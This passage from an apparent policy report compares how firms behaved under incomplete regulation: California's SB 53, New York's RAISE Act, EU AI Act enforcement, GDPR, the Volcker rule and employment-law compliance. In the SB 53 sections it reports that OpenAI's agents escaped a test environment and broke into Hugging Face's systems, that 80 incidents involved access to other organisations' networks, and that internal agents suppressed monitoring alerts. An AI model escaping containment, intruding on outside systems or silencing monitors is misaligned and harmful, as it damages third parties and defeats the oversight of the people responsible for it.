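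OpenAI disclosed its incident in July 2026, when its duties were in force but the Commission could not yet issue fines. A fine for that incident would test whether the Commission can punish conduct from before its powers began. The Commission avoided that question when asked about the staff literacy duty, and it could avoid it again by looking at whether OpenAI's containment was still inadequate after 2 August.

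As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company. A spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected the Commission to open proceedings in December or January.

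## California and New York made frontier AI developers answer to their own safety plans (2026 to 2027)

The EU had to produce a code, guidelines and a form before developers of general-purpose models could tell what the AI Act required of them. California avoided this by requiring each large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety rules. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, three months after the governor signed it, with no implementing rules and no specialist regulator. New York has adopted much the same design, but its law takes effect a year later and a new office will run it.

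### What a developer must do, and by when

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 calculations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets these duties:

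| Duty | Who | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | From 1 January 2026, with a review at least once a year |
| Publish any material change to the framework, with a justification | Large developers | Within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report on each new model | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | By the day of release |
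| Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses |
| Report a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The framework must describe how the company handles ten matters, including the thresholds it uses to decide that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside evaluators, and the danger that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The statute lets the company set its own thresholds and safeguards. For technical standards, it requires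 only that the framework explain how the company incorporates them, so a late standard cannot delay the law.

A large developer violates SB 53 if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false or misleading statement about its risks or its compliance, or does not follow its own framework. The penalty depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, so one that skips its transparency report faces no fine under SB 53.

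California's other agencies need to do little before developers' duties can work. The Office of Emergency Services runs a reporting channel and reviews the reports it receives. It may write regulations only to accept a federal incident-reporting scheme in place of California's. By 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology must advise whether the law's definitions still fit the technology, but only the legislature can change them.

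### Why California chose this design

Senator Scott Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have regulated frontier models more heavily than SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and convened a group of experts. SB 53 tries to put their report into practice. In its analysis, a California State Assembly committee described the new bill as "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach as "very light-touch". The technology industry lobbied for further cuts, and SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions before it reached the governor, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

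There is also a principled case for the design. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with twelve co-authors, describes a dilemma in which legislators who act early may entrench bad rules and those who wait may leave people exposed. SB 53 trusts the companies, which have most of the expertise, to choose their own practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check what they say. However, the statute provides little for that checking. No agency approves a framework, and SB 53 gives no agency the power to enter a laboratory or test a model. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, so the state has been hiring expertise, but in November 2026 the report was still offering advice on how detailed the frameworks should be and which companies the law should cover.

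### The frameworks already existed

The rules could take effect quickly because the large developers had already written safety plans. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that these developers published such plans voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. From 1 January 2026, the law required them to have a plan and follow it.

OpenAI's plan was its Preparedness Framework, an internal system for rating how dangerous a model is. In May 2026 it also published the Frontier Governance Framework, which rates each new model in four areas: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Each area has three risk tiers, and the company has promised to apply specific safeguards at each tier, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini,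 2026). The Preparedness Framework did not assess loss of control.

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Newsom warning against a "patchwork of state rules" (OpenAI, 2025). PYMNTS reported that OpenAI asked California in the letter to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 did not fully adopt this proposal.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

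Within six weeks of the law taking effect, an outside group accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, meaning it might help someone cause significant harm through hacking.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards meant to stop models with high cyber risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. OpenAI answered that it needed the safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. OpenAI itself called the framework's wording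 "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

On the Midas Project's reading, the framework called for safeguards once OpenAI rated the model "high", so if they were missing, OpenAI broke its own framework and therefore the law. On OpenAI's reading, the requirement also depended on whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this, and it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including an internal Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

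So OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it, chose the tests and judged the results. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the documents and wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The timing also counts against OpenAI, which put its clarification in the report on the model the rule would have affected. But its reading is not absurd, because a model that can hack but cannot act for long on its own is less likely to get out of control. A company could reasonably save its strictest safeguards for models that can do both.

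It is hard to predict how a judge would rule on this. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the side that drafted it, and they must interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes. But they are also reluctant to punish anyone for breaking an unclear rule. Good faith would only partly protect OpenAI. SB 53 excuses a false statement about compliance if it was reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such exception for a company that fails to follow its framework.

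The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Midas Project could not itself sue under SB 53, so the dispute remained in the press.

### Two documents, and which of them binds

The Midas Project's next complaint, in September 2026, was simpler. OpenAI had promised in May to place each new model in a risk tier in each of the four areas, but its safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview released in June, the full model released in July and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, contained no tiers. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune, adding that a company must then follow them.

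OpenAI said it was confident it complied. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the "foundation" of its approach, and it described the newer document as explaining how its practices fit particular legal requirements. If a court agreed that only the Preparedness Framework binds OpenAI, the missing tiers would not be a breach of its duty to follow that framework. But OpenAI had stated in the newer document what it would do with each new model. If it failed to do this, the attorney general could argue that the document itself was a misleading statement about how the company manages its risks.

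SB 53 does not define what counts as one violation. The maximum penalty here would be $3 million if a court counted each release, or $12 million if it counted each missing tier. Both amounts are small compared with the AI Act's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover.

The four areas and three tiers gave outsiders specific commitments to check, and they found the gap. A developer that writes only that it "considers relevant risks before release" is almost impossible to catch breaking its plan. SB 53 therefore gives a company's lawyers a reason to remove precise commitments, though the plan must still say something about all ten required matters.

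### How far a company can lower its own bar

A developer may also change its framework. In a hypothetical case, a framework requires extra security once a model succeeds on 50% of a set of hacking tests, and a new model succeeds on 60%. On 1 March the developer raises the threshold to 70%. It releases the model on 2 March without the extra security and publishes the new framework, with its reasons, on 31 March. The developer has met the 30-day deadline for publishing changes and has apparently followed its framework throughout.

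The statute requires a justification but sets no standard for an adequate one. Publicity is the main restraint. At release the developer must summarise its assessments and their results, so for four weeks readers could compare the 60% score with the old 50% threshold still on the website. The attorney general might call that mismatch misleading. Once the company publishes the new framework, anyone can see that it relaxed its rule to suit a product.

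Developers do sometimes follow their own rules even when doing so slows their work. In August 2026 OpenAI said that Astra had reached a critical cybersecurity threshold and that the company had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger controls, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). It is hard to credit SB 53 with the pause, because it came a month after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems and the company had plenty of other reasons to be careful.

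### An escape that did not have to be reported

California told OpenAI's critics something surprising about the Hugging Face break-in, which was that it did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and a person dies or is injured;
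- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and a person dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

OpenAI had lost control of its models, but nobody was hurt. The last item gives the strongest argument for a duty to report, because the models were supposed to be in an isolated test environment and the test was not designed to make them deceive anyone. But the models mainly attacked another company, and it is debatable whether they deceived OpenAI.

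SB 53 suits this kind of event better than the AI Act in one respect, because it explicitly requires a framework to cover internal use, while how far the AI Act applies before a model's release is disputed. But SB 53's incident definitions mostly require death or injury. Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the broader bill, says settling for SB 53 was a mistake.

OpenAI also wanted the law to go further. On 21 August it asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security controls, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells AI control systems, told Fortune that the extra cost could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals, but thought the safeguards might still be needed.

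OpenAI could have committed to the monitoring without new legislation by adding it to its own framework, which SB 53 would then have required it to follow. Only an amendment would bind its competitors, and that is a fair reason to ask for one, since a laboratory that slows down alone may lose ground to one that does not. TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that OpenAI had not said whether it would monitor models during training if the amendment failed. The request reached Sacramento in the last days of the legislative session, leaving little time to pass it.

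### The attorney general's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta began building a specialist team only after the law took effect. In February 2026 he told Reuters about a new AI accountability programme, while his office was investigating Elon Musk's xAI over sexualised images made by its chatbot (Reuters, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). After the Hugging Face break-in, the office opened a formal investigation of OpenAI, and at the end of September it served a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

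California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine about conduct that endangers the community, according to the CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026). Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them.

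SB 53 offers the attorney general neither remedy. It provides for penalties of up to $1 million, and the state had already taken the view that the break-in was not a reportable incident. But it expressly does not limit remedies under other laws, so Bonta could still use them. The Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that break other statutes, so breaches of SB 53 could still become part of the case. General law filled a similar gap in Brazil before its data protection regulator existed.

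The investigation also produced information that SB 53 had not made public. Bonta said OpenAI had told investigators of 80 incidents involving loss of control and access to other organisations' networks and websites, and had then failed to supply the details they wanted. Some may also have been reported to the Office of Emergency Services, but outsiders cannot tell, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law and the office's first annual summary, with anonymised figures, is not due until after 1 January 2027.

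OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards it has published since July. Bonta's complaint relies heavily on such disclosures, including OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. That incident seems to fit SB 53's item on deception better than the Hugging Face break-in does. The lawsuit may also lead other laboratories to publish less, which would weaken a law that depends on what they disclose.

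### New York adds an office

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, originally would have required developers to send their full safety protocols to the attorney general on request and publish a redacted version. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Legislators agreed to amend it, and Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

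New York addressed the vagueness by copying California. The two laws now have the same requirements for frameworks and transparency reports and the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Developers therefore have familiar duties, but the amended text is no more specific about what a safe model is and leaves companies to decide that for themselves. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*.

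New York's law differs mainly in creating a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers must file disclosures with the office, which will run channels for reporting incidents and shares enforcement with the attorney general. The office may also write rules "as needed", according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, whereas California's emergency office can write them only on one narrow point. New York could therefore set a minimum standard for frameworks without new legislation.

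New York's office had nine months between the amendments and the start date, while California's attorney general had three between signature and start. The office did not yet have a name when the law firm Davis Polk described the Act. If it is short of staff on 1 January, developers can still publish their frameworks, most of which California already requires. A shortage would affect filings and incident reports more, because someone has to receive and read them. Late rules would cause less trouble than they did for New York City's hiring law, where employers needed the rules to know whether they were covered. Developers that have built their plans around California's law might have to revise them if New York later requires more.

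Illinois has since passed a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). If a developer writes one framework for several states, enforcers in each can hold it to the same text. Weakening that framework would lower the standard the developer must meet in every state that has not set its own minimum.

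## What firms did while parts of the law were missing

California's frontier AI law could start at once because large developers had already written safety plans. European device makers, however, needed certificates from organisations that hardly existed yet. The table compares all eight laws, counting the gap from the day a duty became binding on firms.

| Law | Missing part | Length of the gap | Who could enforce meanwhile | What firms did | How the gap closed | Strength of the evidence |
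|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection (GDPR) | Guidance, especially on cookies; well-funded regulators | One to five years, depending on the country | National authorities, many short of money or powers | Added policies and notices, kept most trackers | National guidelines, fines and complaints, but not everywhere | Strong on what websites showed, weaker on why |
| EU payment security (PSD2) | Working software along the whole payment chain | 15 months in the EU, 30 in the UK | National regulators, which held back | Left most of the work until the last months | One EU-wide end date with progress reports | Fairly strong, though firms supplied the figures |
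| Brazil's data protection law (LGPD) | Regulator | Over ten months | Courts, prosecutors and consumer agencies | Rushed to consultants, or did little | Regulator gained its powers in August 2021 | Good on court rulings, weak on firms |
| EU medical devices (MDR) | Certifiers, standards, database | From May 2021, with extensions to 2028 | National authorities | Renewed old certificates, dropped some products | More certifiers and conditional extensions | Good on certificates, weak on lost products |
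| New York City hiring software | Final rules, a firm definition of scope | Six months; scope still open | City department, which held back | Mostly published nothing | City finished its rules but left the loophole | Good on published audits, poor on silent employers |
| EU high-risk AI | Standards, guidelines, national authorities | None, because the EU postponed the duties | Nobody under these rules | Worked from drafts, or waited | New dates in 2027 and 2028 | Weak |
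| EU general-purpose AI | Power to investigate and fine | 12 months | Nobody under these rules | Several of the largest developers had published no training summaries after seven months | Commission gained its powers in August 2026 | Good on summaries, poor on safety work |
| California frontier AI | Minimum standard for safety plans | No closing date | Attorney general | Relied on plans they already had | Still open | Weak: few companies, disputed facts |

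All eight laws had a gap or narrowly avoided one, so they cannot show how firms behave when every part is ready on time. Firms put off unpleasant work even when nothing is missing. Nearly all the evidence is observational, and some comes from interested parties, such as the trade associations of device makers and retailers. Five patterns still look plausible, though none fits every case.

### Do firms start with what is visible and cheap?

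In the weeks before the GDPR applied, half of the websites in one large sample updated their privacy policies, but the number of trackers on the sites hardly changed. California's developers also had an easy start, since publishing an existing safety plan takes little work.

The pattern does not hold in New York City, where some employers paid for a bias audit but did not publish it, although publishing was free. Large AI developers went months without publishing the EU's six-page training data form. According to Slaughter and May's *Just in time*, developers must post the form on their website and on every public channel through which they distribute the model, so anyone could notice that it was missing.

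The audit and the training data form could both help someone sue, whereas a privacy notice mostly protects the company that posts it. Firms seem to begin with duties that are inexpensive, visible and safe to make public. That pattern does not explain Brazil, where the regulator was still inspecting large organisations in 2025 for failing to name a data protection officer. Naming one costs little and gives claimants nothing to use, so those organisations probably did not expect a penalty.

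Researchers also see more of the visible duties. Anyone can count cookie notices, but few outsiders can check an AI developer's risk assessment.

### Who writes the rules in the meantime?

The online advertising industry wrote its own format for recording consent, and the card networks wrote the protocol for payment checks. Companies in both industries had to exchange data with one another, so they needed a single format and could not wait for a public body to provide one.

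Companies that can comply alone have less reason to agree on a common approach. New York's auditors each chose their own methods, and a few tested hiring tools on random numbers. In California, each large developer wrote its own safety plan. California is the only one of the eight cases in which the largest firms set the terms individually, and they could do so because the legislature asked them to.

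In other cases, someone other than the regulated firms filled the gaps in the law. Brazilian judges worked out what consent meant, and European certifiers decided how much clinical evidence a device needed. Independent experts drafted the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, so the developers who commented on it could influence the text but did not decide it.

Late standards matter most where a law's own duties conflict. Just Security gives the example of the AI Act, which requires a high-risk system to be accurate and also requires that people can oversee it. If nobody can effectively oversee the most accurate version of a system, the developer needs a standard that sets which requirement takes priority. Until one exists, the developer decides for itself and risks having a court or regulator later reject its answer, as the Belgian authority rejected much of the advertising industry's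 consent framework. But by then thousands of websites had used the framework for almost four years, so the industry had suffered little for being wrong.

### Do legislators postpone only when firms depend on someone else?

The EU gave device makers more time when certifiers were scarce, and it postponed its high-risk AI duties when standards were late. It kept the start date for its rules on general-purpose AI models, where the main gap was that the Commission could not yet enforce them. The GDPR also started on time, although many regulators lacked money or powers.

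This difference is likely because a manufacturer without a certifier cannot sell its product, so it complains loudly, and patients may too, whereas a firm without a regulator loses nothing and has no reason to lobby for delay. The people the law should protect do lose, but they may not know that anything is missing.

Brazil is a less convincing example than it seems. Its law started without a regulator, but Congress had already delayed it once, and a further delay failed only on a procedural point. Colorado is a clear counterexample. Its AI law referred companies to existing standards, yet legislators delayed it because they could not agree on what it should require. The EU's high-risk rules are only a partial example, since most developers could legally have complied without the standards.

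Regulators sometimes delay enforcing a law that legislators have not postponed. European banking authorities held off enforcing payment checks because shops, banks and card networks all depended on one another. That fits the pattern of delays caused by interdependence, but New York City's department held off because its own rules were unfinished.

### Leaving the market

Some firms withdrew where they had little to lose. Some American newspapers blocked European readers when the GDPR took effect. Device makers said in surveys that they had cut their product ranges in Europe, and one employer said it had decided not to use automated hiring tools for jobs in New York City.

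The largest AI developers have kept selling in Europe. Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice but has published training summaries for its models. Some online shops kept their European customers but processed the payments through firms outside the EU.

A company can also stay in the EU market without complying. In August 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported finding a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, although DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and several others had recently released models. The researchers may have missed some documents, and companies do not have to publish summaries for models they do not offer in the EU. But a developer with no European offices or assets has less to fear from a fine than Microsoft does, and people can download an open model even if its developer has not published a summary.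 Withdrawal is therefore a poor measure of how much a law costs companies, because it does not count companies that ignore the law, and those with the most European revenue are the least able to leave.

### Does enforcement bring more compliance, of poor quality?

The training summaries seem to fit this pattern best. In March 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues noted that some developers had published only a paragraph or two about training data among their other documentation. By August, when the Commission's powers began, the AI Accountability Lab had assessed 39 summaries and counted 20 as missing. By December the lab had found 80 summaries, and most of those from large developers had middling or poor grades.

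But the lab had also counted 46 models without a summary. On these figures, about two thirds of models had one in August and slightly under two thirds in December. The counts are not strictly comparable, because the August count covers summaries the researchers had assessed and the December count covers all those they had found. The lab may also have searched more widely by the end of the year. Still, the figures suggest that the number of summaries grew largely because the number of models did, and that enforcement had not yet cleared the backlog.

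Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggested that the developers were in "a game of chicken", each waiting for a rival to publish the first fully compliant summary. That would make sense for a company worried about copyright suits, because the first to publish in detail draws lawyers' attention and shows regulators how much disclosure is possible. Companies that publish later can copy whatever the Commission has not challenged.

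The best summaries came from small developers of open models, such as the Swiss AI Initiative and the French company Pleias. Good documentation helps these developers because they want other people to build on their models, and several published their summaries before anyone could fine them. Their small size alone does not explain this. Deng and colleagues, who studied AI companies more generally, found that start-ups have a harder time than large technology companies making room for work on fairness and transparency, because survival and speed come first. The small developers at the top of the table are unusual in having made openness part of their purpose.

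Other cases suggest that the official start of enforcement matters less than whether firms expect someone to check. The share of payments that broke the rules fell from 60% to 11% within four months of the European deadline, although firms achieved much of this by classifying payments as exempt. French websites improved more after large fines than when the regulator's grace period ended. In New York City, where enforcement depended on complaints that hardly anyone made, researchers found fewer published employer audits in the second year than in the first.

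### The Volcker rule: smaller trading books, similar risk

The eight cases lack a good comparison group, so it is hard to tell what firms would have done without the law. The Volcker rule, an American banking rule in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, offers a better test. It bans banks from trading for their own profit and limits their investments in hedge funds and private equity. Banks may still trade for customers and to hedge (offset risks they already hold). Permitted trading is difficult to distinguish from banned trading, and Congress left that task to regulators.

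The Volcker Rule's ban took effect in July 2012, when regulators had only a draft definition. That April, they had announced that banks had until July 2014 to comply fully, in a joint statement posted by the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator (*Volcker Rule Conformance Period Clarified*, 2012). The final rules followed in December 2013, when the Federal Reserve extended the deadline by a year (*Agencies issue final rules implementing the Volcker rule*, 2013). The ban was therefore in effect for seventeen months without a final definition, though banks did not yet have to comply fully.

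Keppo and Korte studied how banks responded to the announcement, using quarterly data from 2004 to 2013 on all US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. As they explain in VoxEU's *Full compliance?*, they assumed the rule would most affect companies with large trading books (the assets a bank holds to trade) and large investments outside banking. They then compared how these companies and the others changed after July 2010. If both groups shrink their trading by the same amount, the cause is probably something general, such as a weak market, while any extra reduction in the affected group points to the rule.

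The affected banks cut their trading books, as a share of total assets, by 2.34% more than other banks did, according to the published study *Risk Targeting and Policy Illusions*. Hedge funds, which the ban did not cover, were growing at the time, so a general retreat from trading is unlikely to explain the cuts.

The affected banks' trading books shrank, but their overall risk did not fall more than other banks'. One of the researchers' measures adds a bank's return on assets to its capital as a share of assets, and divides the sum by the standard deviation of its returns. A hypothetical bank with a return of 1%, capital of 9% and a standard deviation of 2% scores 5, so its returns would have to fall five standard deviations below average to wipe out its capital. Scores improved across the industry after 2010, but if anything the affected banks improved less than the rest.

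The affected banks also seem to have hedged less. A trading book can reduce a bank's total risk if it gains when loans do badly. After the rule passed, trading and lending profits became less closely linked at the average bank but more closely linked at the most affected banks, so trading at the most affected banks offset less of their lending losses. Keppo and Korte conclude that banks have a target level of risk, and that when a rule restricts one way of taking risk, they find another.

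A conference presentation with the same main title, *Risk Targeting and Policy Illusions* (Chung, Korte and colleagues, 2015), supports this with a mathematical model of a bank that chooses its trading, borrowing and dividends to pay its owners as much as possible over time. In the model, the Volcker rule raises a bank's chance of default by 14% on average. That number depends heavily on the model's assumptions, so the statistical results deserve more weight.

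These studies have weaknesses too. The affected banks were the biggest traders, and the financial crisis had given them other reasons to cut their trading and change how they hedged. *The effects of revenue diversification on financial stability* adds that regulators wrote the rule over several years while banks adapted to signals from the drafts and comments, so no single date separates "before" from "after". Comparing two groups of banks reduces these problems but does not remove them.

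Banks may also have changed more once the rule was fully in place. Using regulators' data on weekly trading profits, Falato, Iercosan and Zikes (2021) found in *Banks as Regulated Traders* that US banks' profits depended strongly on the stock market before the Volcker rule and much less afterwards, though banks still took risks on credit and currencies. This is consistent with Keppo and Korte, because a bank can bet less on shares and still run the same total risk.

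The first of the five patterns therefore holds up in part. Banks did move early to shrink the figure that investors and regulators could read in their accounts. But this was not cheap, since some closed whole trading desks and sold their stakes in hedge funds. They complied with the wording of an unfinished rule while keeping the risk it was meant to reduce.

### When courts accept a firm's own procedures

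The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied a longer gap, which began when the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without specifying what employers had to do to prevent it. Employers responded with antidiscrimination policies, complaint procedures and equal opportunity offices, many of which had no authority over hiring or promotion. Much of the research on symbolic compliance grew out of her work.

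Edelman argued that the courts then made the problem worse. Lawyers told employers that such procedures would protect them, and later made the same argument to judges. As the procedures became common, judges came to see them as a sign of a fair employer, even though no statute required them. In time, the procedures employers used to look compliant became part of what the law meant. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", because the law's content comes partly from the organisations it regulates.

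Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested the idea on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They counted a judge as deferring when the judge treated an employer's procedure as evidence that it had not discriminated, without seriously examining whether the procedure worked. Judges deferred more often over time, and did so most when workers had little power and when the case turned on something nobody could observe directly, such as an employer's motive.

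*When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) describes a case from 2000 in which a company told employees to report harassment to their immediate supervisor. Although the plaintiff's supervisor was the alleged harasser, the court accepted the policy as a defence, holding that "any reasonable policy will do".

They then analysed how deference related to the outcomes of the same 1,024 opinions. By 1999, judges deferred in over 35% of district court opinions, compared with 20–30% in the 1970s and 1980s. For each procedure a judge accepted in this way, the worker's odds of winning anything were about two thirds lower, after controlling for the type of case, the court and other factors. For a worker with the sample's average 43% chance of winning, that corresponds to a chance of about 20%. Workers did almost as badly when judges deferred as when judges examined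 the procedure and found it adequate.

This does not prove that deference made workers lose. A judge may decide for the employer on other grounds and mention its complaints procedure afterwards to strengthen the opinion. Krieger and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule this out, but they give two reasons to doubt that it fully explains the link. The link held when they compared opinions by the same judge. It also held when employers asked for a ruling without a trial. Judges may not draw conclusions against the worker at that stage, so a judge who deferred on purpose would be breaking a clear rule. The sample leaves out the many complaints that never reached a written opinion.

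None of the eight laws has produced this kind of deference yet, and it may be too early. Appeal courts in the sample showed none before 1980, about sixteen years after the Civil Rights Act. The one industry standard that courts have examined closely, the advertising industry's consent framework, did badly. California's law is more exposed to deference because it requires a company to follow its own safety plan. Judges also can't easily observe whether a laboratory manages catastrophic risk well, much as they can't easily observe an employer's motive, so they may have little to rely on besides the company's documents.

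Some procedures do change outcomes. Krieger and colleagues cite research finding that plans with numerical goals and deadlines for hiring women and minorities increased their share of management jobs when employers were accountable for the plans. Diversity training and diversity evaluations did little. Outsiders can see both an equal opportunity office and a hiring target, but only the target gives them a number to compare with the result.

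### What reviews of AI practice found in 2026

AI companies now have many more procedures than they did a few years ago. Deng and colleagues found that, before about 2022, fairness testing and documentation depended on a few motivated employees. More recent studies describe dedicated jobs, company policies and internal audits, and at some firms good documentation counts towards an employee's performance targets.

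It is less certain whether these procedures change products. In more than 120 of the 161 studies reviewed, companies gave this work lower priority than other AI development. Some practitioners feared it was turning into a box-ticking exercise because they had too little time to do it properly. Studies of finance, healthcare and recruitment, where older laws apply, found that companies often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. Deng and colleagues warn that the industry may be repeating the pattern Edelman found in employment law.

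The reviewers also report that firms respond to laws before anyone enforces them, as banks did with the Volcker rule. Employees cite upcoming rules, such as the EU AI Act, to persuade managers to pay for staff and tools. Privacy ranked first in all four surveys that asked practitioners to rank their concerns, which the reviewers connect to existing privacy law. This may be the best sign that even a law whose first effects on websites were mostly cosmetic can change what people inside companies care about. But practitioners may also rank privacy first because the public does.

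Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft sells AI and must comply with these laws. This is a minor concern because the review is hardly flattering to the industry. A bigger concern is that few of the studies cover generative AI. The reviewers call for research inside frontier laboratories, where pressure to release models quickly may change how procedures work.

*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) goes further and proposes that more regulatory pressure produces more visible structures, such as ethics committees, without a matching increase in control over what a company releases. Its examples include advisory committees that cannot veto a product. The payment rules count against a strong version of this hypothesis, since banks and shops did install the checks once they had a firm date. It is more plausible for duties that a company can meet with a committee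 or a document. Testing it would require data on how often these committees delayed or stopped a product before and after a law took effect, which companies rarely publish.

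## Choices about order and timing for frontier AI rules

Firms tend to begin with duties that are cheap, visible and safe to make public, so legislators can shape what firms do first by choosing which duties to require first. In the United States that choice is still open for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Congress has passed no law on it, though OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, advocacy groups and members of both parties have published plans. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines OpenAI's plan clause by clause and finds that its obligations look like a list but depend on one another. Audits need qualified auditors and comparable reports need agreed tests, and neither exists yet.

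### Settling the law's content before firms act or afterwards

In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow compared laws whose requirements are worked out before people act with laws whose requirements are worked out afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is set before anyone drives, while a ban on driving at excessive speed leaves the judge who hears the case to decide what was excessive. Working out the requirements early takes more effort from the state, which has to study the conduct in advance, but drivers, police and courts can then apply the law easily. Working them out late saves that study but takes more effort in every case. Detailed rules written in advance are therefore better for conduct that many people repeat in much the same way, and general duties are better for conduct that is rare and varied.

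When a technology changes quickly, research done before writing a rule has less time to pay for itself. In a hypothetical example, a detailed testing rule costs $10 million to research, and without it regulators and courts spend $1 million per new model deciding how a general duty applies. If five developers each release three models a year, the rule breaks even after ten models, which takes eight months. If the rule is out of date after six months, the general duty is cheaper.

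AI rules have so far become outdated quickly. In *A Moving Target*, Leicht writes that the EU's drafters first aimed the AI Act at finished applications and added general-purpose models at the last minute. Developers then began improving results by letting models compute longer on each question, which the Act's training threshold does not measure. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) find the same weakness in SB 1047, California's vetoed bill. OpenAI's small model o1-mini almost certainly fell below the bill's training threshold, yet it beat many frontier models at coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies by their AI spending instead of models by their size.

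A court cannot undo an AI-assisted attack by awarding damages, and the losses may exceed what the developer owns. Khan sees this as the weakest point of OpenAI's plan, which would let a developer release a model against the government's advice and answer for the consequences later.

### A fixed date or a start when the support is ready

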